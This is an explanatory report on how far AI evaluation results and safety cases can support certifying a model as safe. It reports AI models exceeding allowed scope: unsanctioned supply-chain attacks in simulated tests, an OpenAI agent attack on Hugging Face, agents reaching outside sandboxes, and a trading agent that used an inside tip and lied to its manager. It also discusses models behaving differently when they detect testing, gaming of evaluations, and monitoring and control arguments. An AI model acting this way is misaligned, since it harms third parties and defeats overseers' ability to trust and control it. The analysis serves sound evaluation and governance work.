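# How far evaluation results can support the safety certification of AI models

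## What AI evaluations are, and what it means to certify a model as safe

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The model is the trained network, and the system is that network with its safeguards, tools and access rules, as people use it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate their own models before release, and since late 2023 government institutes have tested them too. Certification is a practice from older industries in which a recognised body, such as a vehicle authority, formally states that a product, process or organisation meets a specified requirement, and other people rely on that statement. Developers, officials and lawmakers would like evaluation results to support a similar statement about AI models, usually that a given model is safe to release. Evaluators mostly did not design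 their tests for that use, and the British government's testing institute has said so since 2024.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance (a process called elicitation), so they often switch off protections that would make it refuse. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran such a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started on one attacking machine, with no login for the company's domain. Its only goal was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded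 in 12 out of 12 runs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Behaviour evaluations test what a model tends to do unasked. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, the UK AI Security Institute gave the model a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it would attack software outside the scope of that exercise. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were at risk. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being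 told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. It also gives the institute's main reservation, which is that the model may have picked up signs that its surroundings were simulated and acted differently because of them.

Safeguard evaluations measure how hard it is to get past a system's protections. In autumn 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation, gave 134 language models 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack would need answered. Eighty-one models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and the remaining two passed provisionally, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that safeguards improved over two years of UK AISI testing,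 but some form of bypass still works on every system the institute has tested.

The meaning of a result depends on which of these kinds of evaluation produced it. UK AISI ran both the Zero Energy test and the supply-chain test with OpenAI's cyber protections switched off, so the results describe the models, not the product customers use. The Tech Against Terrorism counts measure whether models refuse requests, and a model that refuses every request may still be able to fulfil them all.

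Evaluators use the same methods for different kinds of evaluation: automated question sets, longer tasks in which the model works as an agent with tools, red-teaming (specialists probe the model by hand), and uplift studies, which compare people working with the model to people working with existing tools such as a search engine. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sorts these by effort. Automated tests take a few days, manual follow-up takes one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming or a human study can take several weeks. A worrying result at one level triggers the next. The institute left open how often the quick tests miss something the slow ones would catch. This gap matters because a reassuring quick result triggers no follow-up. The institute advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

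Developers run evaluations in-house, and third-party evaluators such as UK AISI run more. UK AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Outside government, there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Two of the better known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, and Apollo Research, a British evaluator. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was called until February 2025, described early work by both. METR asked an AI agent to steal a volunteer student's login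 details. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Apollo Research put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal and then had a "colleague" pass it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and frequently lied about it when its manager asked.

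### What certification means for a car

Car crash testing shows what certification involves. Under United Nations Regulation No. 94, which European countries apply, a test car hits a deformable barrier at 56 kilometres an hour, with 40% of the car's width overlapping the barrier. Instruments in the dummies record the loads on the head, chest and legs, and the regulation sets a limit for each. A national authority then approves or refuses the type of car. The manufacturer needs this approval to sell the car and must keep later cars the same as the one tested. If they differ, the authority can withdraw the approval.

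So the crash-test certificate rests on a stated requirement, a test that the industry and its regulators accept, a recognized certifying body, and consequences for failing. Its claim is also quite narrow, and nobody takes it to mean that the car is safe at twice the test speed or with a drunk driver. People trust this claim because decades of accident research connect the readings from crash-test dummies to human injuries, and because the cars sold are, for these purposes, the same as the car tested.

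AI models have little of this. The requirements and tests are not well established. The AI Safety Institute wrote in February 2024 that its field had "virtually no established standards of best practice". Institutes in different countries still use different assessments, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the mismatch between the British and American ones, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The evaluators' standing is also weak. UK AISI is not a regulator and has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Evaluation results also have no automatic consequences. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained in 2024 that UK AISI could neither block a release nor attach conditions to one, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI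 Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

A model's abilities can also change after it is tested. A developer can update the model, connect it to new tools or let customers train it further. Outsiders can publish a better agent framework the month after the test, which lets the model do more even though its developer has changed nothing. The AI Security Institute treats each of these changes as a reason to test again.

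### Finding, inference and decision

Accounts of AI testing often do not distinguish between a finding ("the model failed this task in our test"), an inference ("the risk is low") and a decision ("the model may be released"). The inference depends on findings and on a good deal else, and somebody has to take responsibility for the decision.

Anyone with the model and the simulated network could check that GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, but that failure does not show that the model poses little danger to computer networks. A model that cannot break into a hardened network can still do damage by another route. GPT-5.6 Sol completed supply-chain attacks in 6.3% of the simulated runs conducted by the UK's AI Security Institute. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the model also accounted for two of the 19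 unsanctioned actions that the institute recorded across 122 test runs in late July 2026, and that some of the 19 reached real people and systems. The institute had noted in 2024 that performance varies so much between cyber domains that a low score in one does not settle how much help a model would give in another.

Drawing a conclusion about risk from an evaluation score requires a risk model, which describes who might use the system, against what targets, and through what steps the measured ability would lead to harm. Without one, the institute wrote, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks".

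Alarming results need the same care as reassuring ones. Zero Energy was in some ways easier to attack than a real network. No security staff were watching, the evaluators had turned off a Windows protection for stored credentials, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. It was harder in other ways, because real networks tend to have old equipment and users that attackers can exploit. UK AISI also thought that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve the models' results. I see no fixed adjustment that would convert twelve successes out of twelve into a success rate against real companies.

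Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, kept the steps separate when he commented on the result. According to Help Net Security, he warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That inference draws on his agency's knowledge of the security practices it commonly encounters, which no test of a model measured. The decision he recommends, to patch within hours and review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, makes sense even if the inference turns out to be somewhat too pessimistic.

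Developers currently decide whether to release their models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes UK AISI's findings as helping companies make their own deployment decisions. A developer that learns of the 29.2% figure could delay the model, restrict who gets it, or release it with the protections that the evaluators had switched off, which OpenAI designed to block this behaviour. The choice depends not only on the figure but also on how well the protections work, what the model is good for and how much harm is tolerable. Some developers and governments try to settle part of this beforehand by setting a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which they must act. This ties the decision to the finding, though setting the threshold still requires judgement.

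### UK AISI's own statements on certification

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) has been more cautious about what its results show than many people who cite them. In its February 2024 account of its approach, it wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It also said it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. Computer Weekly reported that when AISI published its first test results that May, it repeated that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

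Later in 2024, the AI Security Institute gave a fuller judgement in *Early lessons*. It called the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", by which it meant providing confident assurance that a particular system is safe. That judgement is about the state of the science, so it could change as the science improves. The February statement instead describes what the institute was trying to do.

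No public revision of either statement was known as of early December 2026. The institute has added a note to *Early lessons* about its change of name but left the judgement on certification in place. Its later remarks are consistent with the earlier ones. According to Help Net Security, the institute said after the supply-chain tests of September 2026 that fully assessing a model's behaviour would also require spotting kinds of failure that no earlier model had shown, which it called an open technical question. A change may still come through policy. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces that the institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion among the G20 countries. Such standards could state the requirement that a certificate needs, but would not by themselves provide a test of whether a model meets it.

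### How far the results can go

Some critics hold that evaluations cannot certify safety at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that safety is not a property a model has in isolation, and that developers can game the tests by training on the questions or choosing which tests to run. Others think results can support a claim of safety as one part of a safety case, a written argument that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that it is hard to say whether evaluations are sufficient at any given time, but he counts them among the best evidence the industry has. A more modest proposal is to certify organisations while the tests improve, by checking how developers manage risk or whether testing firms are competent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service could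 certify the testing firms. Officials may have to decide on whatever evidence exists. The Associated Press reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told lawmakers in November 2026 that UK AISI believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. These positions overlap. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants a regulator with statutory power to approve models before they reach the market, which would have to rule on much the same evidence.

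## Writing down the safety claim that the evidence must support

Whoever approves a model, whether the developer, as now, or a regulator with new powers, needs a claim that evidence can count for or against. "This model is safe" is too vague for that. Nobody can test every use by every person, and the claim doesn't specify which uses matter. If a customer later did serious harm with the model, the developer could say it had meant safe for ordinary users, safe with the filters on, or no worse than a search engine, and any of these would be compatible with the original claim.

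A developer can make the claim testable by specifying seven things:

- the system and its version, including its tools
- the safeguards in place, or the fact that the claim does not depend on them
- the users, and whether they reach the model through the developer's servers or download it
- the harm in question
- the level of risk that the developer or regulator will tolerate
- the period, since attackers' methods improve after release
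- the confidence that the developer has in the claim

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring, then restored some access. A model that works for longer has more chances to do something unwanted, so accurate results from shorter tasks would not have supported a safety claim about this use.

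For an invented model, a claim with all seven parts could read:

> Customers use version 3.2 through the developer's servers, with a web browser and a code-running tool. In the six months after release, it will not enable a technically trained person with little security knowledge, $1,000 and several weeks to find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a junior security professional can. The developer is 90% confident that this holds even if every safeguard fails.

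This claim is about as narrow as a crash-test certificate. It does not cover professional criminals, attacks on ordinary companies or anything the model might do unasked. It would still be true if the model gave an attacker some help, as long as that help stayed below a stated level.

### How a safety case works

A precise claim still needs an argument that connects it to the evidence. Companies in nuclear energy, aviation and rail make that argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is part of the debate among researchers about how to apply the practice to AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) list four components of a safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI*: the objective, the scope, the argument and the evidence. They insist that the objective be about an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. A developer could truthfully write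 "We tested the model with the best available methods" about a dangerous model, because that sentence only describes a process.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches such a case for cyberattacks. The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and UK AISI. Its template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, in which the writer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to check directly against evidence. For example, "the system cannot help cyberattackers" is too vague to check, so the writer might narrow it to the claim that the system scored below a given baseline on a given set of tasks, which anyone with the test records can check.

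Most arguments that connect the levels use decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by arguing that cyber risk is acceptable if the risk from each kind of attack is acceptable. This assumes that the list of parts is complete and that risks which are tolerable individually are also tolerable together. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to examine, as when poor results on test programs stand in for poor results on real software. It assumes that the two things don't differ in a way that matters.

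The writer also records defeaters, which are specific reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. For example, Goemans and colleagues list the possibility that a new kind of attack causes harm before the developer's monitoring detects it.

### The inability argument

The template makes an inability argument: the system cannot do the dangerous thing, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose it because it was the simplest and best understood, and in 2024 developers largely relied on it, whether or not they spelled it out. It has three steps:

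1. The model fails a set of proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the dangerous activity.
2. So the model lacks the capability that the activity requires.
3. So the model cannot cause the harm, or help someone else cause it.

Only the first step is a test result. The second holds if the evaluators drew out the model's full ability and if no model can have the dangerous capability without also passing the proxy tasks. That last condition requires more than a correlation. If models with high proxy scores also tend to be good at real attacks, a low score is some evidence of inability, but a model could still fail the proxy tasks and carry out the attack by another method.

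The third step depends on the risk model, because an attacker may use the AI model in a way the evaluators did not test, such as to trick an employee into giving up a password.

### A worked example for cyberattacks

The claim about version 3.2 follows one of the template's risk models. The attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or engineer with little or no security knowledge, who attacks critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply, by discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. The comparison is with a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

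Suppose the developer prepares 40 tasks that involve finding vulnerabilities and 40 that involve exploiting them. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant must recover a hidden piece of text from the target system, so scoring is automatic. The developer gives the tasks to people with and without the model, and to the model working alone as an agent. All the scores here are invented.

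| Who attempts the tasks | Discovery tasks solved, of 40 | Exploitation tasks solved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with a search engine | 5 | 3 |
| Non-experts with the model | 8 | 5 |
| The model alone | 6 | 4 |
| Apprentices with a search engine | 16 | 14 |

Non-experts solved eight discovery tasks with the model and five without it, so it would be false to claim that the model gives attackers no help. The test results are consistent with the narrower claim that the model does not raise attackers to the apprentices' level. Whether that claim also holds outside the test depends on the other branches of the argument.

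| Branch of the argument | What the developer can offer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stayed below the apprentices' level | Test records and an independent check of them | Evaluation result |
| The apprentices' scores are a fair baseline | Results from real apprentices | Partly measured; assumes that volunteers perform like attackers |
| Failing these tasks means failing at a real attack | Experts' opinion and some experiments | Mostly judgement |
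| The tests cover the ways attackers would use the model | Experts' opinion | Judgement |
| The evaluators drew out the model's full ability, and it did not hold back | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried | Partly measured |
| Nothing else made the scores too low | Nothing | Assumption |
| No other attacker, method or target matters more | Threat analysis by outside experts | Judgement |
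| New kinds of attack will not cause unacceptable harm | Monitoring, and plans to revise the case or withdraw the model | Promise about future conduct |

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their claim to have identified every important source of low scores is "an assumption unsupported by evidence", and they say the same of their claim to have considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks. For other attackers, they advise testing at least the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is debatable, because the easiest routes for a person may not be the easiest for a model, and UK AISI warns that a low score in one cyber domain does not settle how a model would do in another.

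The template treats each claim as true or false, and its authors suggest that future versions attach probabilities. In the example, seven branches remain besides the scores. If the developer were 90% sure of each, and they were independent, the chance that all seven hold would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At 99% each, it would be about 93%. A model can be harmless even when the argument for its harmlessness is flawed, so the 48% does not imply a 52% chance that the model is dangerous. The branches are also probably not independent, since a team that rushed one part may have rushed others. Still, a developer that claims 90% confidence overall needs to be much more than 90% sure of most branches, and it has only expert opinion to support several of them.

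For the strongest current models, the inability argument fails at its first step in this domain, as GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy shows. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI already had preliminary evidence in August 2026 that Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own risk framework, and it applied its strictest research controls to the model.

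The developer of such a model needs a different argument, and Goemans and colleagues describe two. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system cannot do the harm with its safeguards in place, and the evidence comes largely from safeguard evaluations. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would consistently behave well even though it could do the harm, and supports this largely with behaviour evaluations. The developer would also have to remove the phrase "even if every safeguard fails" from the safety claim.

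### Declaring and justifying the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose making developers answer for the unsupported branches. The two authors, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, want regulation to require that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, and that outside experts review the justifications. For a model that already exists, they name three main assumptions:

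- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- The proxy tasks are valid, so that a model that fails them cannot do the dangerous task.
- The evaluators have adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three when the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators then need to be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do, and they can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training or the ability to train the model further. When the danger is a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify any of them. Such a model might find a route to harm that no person has thought of, or use abilities that its evaluators never found.

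Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), goes further, arguing that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but cannot show that it has no more. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws on one benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. An inability case based on the 5% result would have underestimated what the model could already do.

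That example is strong evidence against trusting a single failed test, but weaker evidence against inability arguments in general. Attackers also have limited time, money and skill, so if evaluators try much harder than a plausible attacker would, they learn something useful even if they don't find the model's true limit. Goemans and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold low enough that a moderate later improvement would not make the model dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart accept the point about attackers in principle, but they doubt that evaluators currently try that much harder than attackers would, particularly when the attackers are states. They also note that evaluators lose their advantage if someone steals the model's weights.

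The two sides disagree most about what should happen when an assumption lacks support. Goemans and colleagues argue that even an imperfect safety case makes developers reason more rigorously and shows where people disagree. Barnett and Thiergart would still run the evaluations but would not let anyone use them to argue that a system is safe. For high-risk systems, they would halt development unless reviewers judged the assumptions very likely to hold. They say many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so regulators who applied this rule strictly would stop much frontier development now. A government that adopted the disclosure requirement without the halt would still learn which parts of a developer's argument rested on judgement.

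### The Nimrod crash and confirmation bias

Safety engineers have long worried that people who write a safety case to show that a system is safe will tend to find that it is. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that a competent safety case would have caught the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

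Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and give too little weight to evidence against it. She wanted safety analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

AI developers have the same temptation, and commercial reasons to give in to it. They usually write the safety case and may also choose the tests. One defeater Goemans and colleagues list is that evaluators could face incentives to pick tasks the model does badly on. In an inability argument, poor performance is the result that allows the model to be released.

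Defenders of safety cases can reply that the format gives critics a specific argument to challenge. Critics can start with the stated defeaters, and a reviewer whose job is to refute the argument is doing roughly what Leveson asked for. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and rename them "risk cases".

Adversarial review should reduce the bias, but the Nimrod case suggests that it may not reduce it by much. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on that case, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do the job properly. A reviewer needs the time and access to find faults, and a reason to want to find them. A list of defeaters has a similar weakness, because the people who wrote the argument may not have thought of every objection.

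### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. On 28 September, OpenAI posted *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that making such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

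The technical guidelines cover alignment during training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set levels of recognition that would block further progress. They should also use versions of the model taken from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models train. Records of agents' actions should be tamper-proof. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

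OpenAI's review process partly answers Leveson's objection. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process in detail. Someone other than the safety case's author looks for holes in it, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the argument, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all affected training. The auditors' access matters because the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes work for the company that wants the model.

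The guidelines leave two large gaps. They apply only to reinforcement learning, as the Indian Express notes, so a training run that satisfied them would not show that the finished model is fit for release. They also consist mostly of practices, whereas Buhl and colleagues require an argument about the outcome, so a developer could follow every guideline without explaining why the remaining risk is low enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks full implementation would greatly improve on current practice, but doubts that it would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

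By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that models must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and from internal use to outside customers. It does not appear to have published a safety case as of early December 2026. According to Bu, the guidelines include a promise to give the public the findings of investigations into serious incidents, and they give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the safety cases.

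Outsiders may get a partial view through four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It has divided this question into four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo plans two public reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

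## Checking that the tests match the system people will use

Whoever reviews the argument for version 3.2 has to decide whether 80 capture-the-flag exercises are good evidence about attacks on a power station. This involves both construct validity, which is whether a test measures what the claim is about, and external validity, which is whether the result holds outside the test conditions.

Refusal rates can lack construct validity as a measure of safety because more refusals don't always mean less harm. Safety tests often count how many harmful requests a model declines, but Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation by whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. By that definition, a refusal can be the wrong answer. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the company's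 example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a refusal test but leave a person in crisis with no support and no route to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second.

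A test can also measure the right thing under the wrong conditions. Anthropic's Siren test checks whether AI agents stray outside the sandbox they are working in. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent Claude models looked or reached outside it 21–32% of the time, but about 2% of the time or less when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message) described the sandbox and its rules. Both figures may be accurate, but a company that wants to predict how its product will behave needs the one from the test whose system prompt resembles the product's.

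Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. The difficulty depends on how the test differs from real use.

### From proxy tasks to real harm

Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a bioweapon, so they use stand-ins such as questions about laboratory methods. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says such tests arguably miss important physical bottlenecks, the practical obstacles to carrying out a known procedure. Epoch AI concludes that the tests make the danger plausible but are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It still thinks Anthropic was largely justified in activating stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Evidence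 that a danger is plausible can be enough to justify a precaution, but it would be a poor basis for a safety certificate.

According to the blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results that often look strong, yet conclude that their models' capabilities are not too dangerous. They usually do not explain why the results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber threats. A reader can spot this gap when a developer moves from a score to a conclusion without naming the obstacle the model supposedly cannot help people overcome.

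Physical uplift studies, in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work, would narrow the gap. Epoch AI thinks they are probably needed to answer the sceptics, but they are too slow to repeat for every model and every danger. The AI Security Institute uses human studies to learn what level of ability would be worrying, then tracks models against that level with cheaper automated tests. This works only if automated scores rise and fall with the results of the human studies. To check that, evaluators would have to run both on several models, because agreement on one model could be a coincidence.

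### From one domain to another

The exercises for version 3.2 cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but not deceiving an employee, and good or bad scores on them would be weak evidence about a model's skill at deception. Wide variation in scores between tested domains is a warning sign that they may not predict performance in untested ones. If a model solves 70% of the tasks on web applications and 10% of those on cryptography, evaluators have little basis for guessing how it would do on the software that controls a water-treatment plant. Similar scores across the tested domains would give them a better basis for that guess, but would not remove the uncertainty.

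Evaluators can choose the right domains by starting from the danger. For cybersecurity, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends working out the threats before designing the tests. The AI Security Institute adds that tests should cover the different kinds of help a model might give an attacker. The model may supply a skill the attacker lacks, or automate work the attacker could already do slowly. A test of specialist knowledge would miss the second kind, even though automation could let one competent criminal attack hundreds of companies. Anthropic recommends that subject experts help design the tests, and Business Standard lists psychologists, biologists and political scientists as examples, depending on the risk.

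### From single prompts to long conversations

Most safety evaluations judge a model's reply to a single prompt written by researchers, according to the reviews cited in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024). The longer tests usually assumed a malicious user, so they provide little evidence about ordinary people whose conversations gradually become harmful.

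Anthropic warns that malicious users extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. In an example that Business Standard describes, a user seems to want help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but together they show that the user is planning a romance scam against vulnerable people.

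Even without escalation, longer conversations give a model more chances to respond badly. Suppose a model responds badly to 1% of messages, independently of its other responses. It would respond badly at least once in about 10% of ten-message conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 39% of fifty-message ones. Escalation could raise both percentages. A developer could accurately report "99% safe responses" even though many long conversations would contain a bad one.

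Evaluators can look for this gap by checking whether failures cluster late in conversations. To narrow it, Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, and counts the whole conversation as a failure if any reply is inappropriate. In its criteria for wellbeing evaluations, Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks researchers to validate them against real usage where possible. For dangers that involve inexperienced people, the AI Security Institute suggests taking prompts directly from recorded conversations with such people.

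Monitoring after release can reveal what the tests left out. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another automated classifier, so misuse that both Claude and the classifier missed would not lower them. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. However, monitoring comes too late to support the original decision to release a model.

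### From the model to the product

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should test models with and without safeguards and report both sets of results. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could get from a model by bypassing the safeguards, retraining the model or stealing its weights. What the public can get is shown by the results with safeguards, which should include how well the safeguards hold up against attack. Most developers at the time reported only one set or the other.

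The four researchers, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, illustrated the point with four models then in wide use. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

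| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying when judged only on knowledge, and o1 looks much like Claude and Gemini when judged only on compliance, although it would be a more knowledgeable assistant for someone who got past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues call this a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation, and their cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance were arbitrary. The chemistry questions are also a proxy, since making a weapon takes much more than answering them correctly.

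The results a developer needs depend on its safety claim. The claim for version 3.2 holds "even if every safeguard fails", so it needs capability results from the model without safeguards. A control argument relies on the safeguards, so it needs results from the model both with and without them. Without the capability results, nobody would know how much harm a failed safeguard could allow.

Testing a model with its protections switched off is dangerous because the model may probe beyond its test environment. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes the results less representative of real use. Version 3.2 comes with a web browser, so an offline test would leave out part of the product.

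Tools and other agents widen the gap further. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from model to system to multiple agents adds sources of variance to the result. Evaluators can detect the problem by changing the system prompt, the tools or the number of agents and checking whether the score changes, as it did in Siren. They can then test the exact configuration that customers will get and change one component at a time. Anthropic distinguishes between observing how a model behaves and testing whether an intervention changed its behaviour. A developer that claims a new filter made its product safer needs the second kind of test, which means running the same tasks with and without the filter.

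### From the tested version to later ones

Evaluators do not always test the version that the public receives. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its work on an earlier model that is "sufficiently similar" to the one due for release, which would help when testing periods are short. It left open how to define similarity. Running the same quick tests on both versions would expose a large difference, and the evaluators could then repeat the slower tests on the released version.

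Even when the right version is tested, the developer may have trained it to pass. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after reading Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which describes the company's testing of the model. Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots during training and used the results to guide the training. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic followed an unstated rule of continuing until the model passed enough of the tests. Any model released under such a rule would pass most of the tests, whether or not the training had removed the underlying problem.

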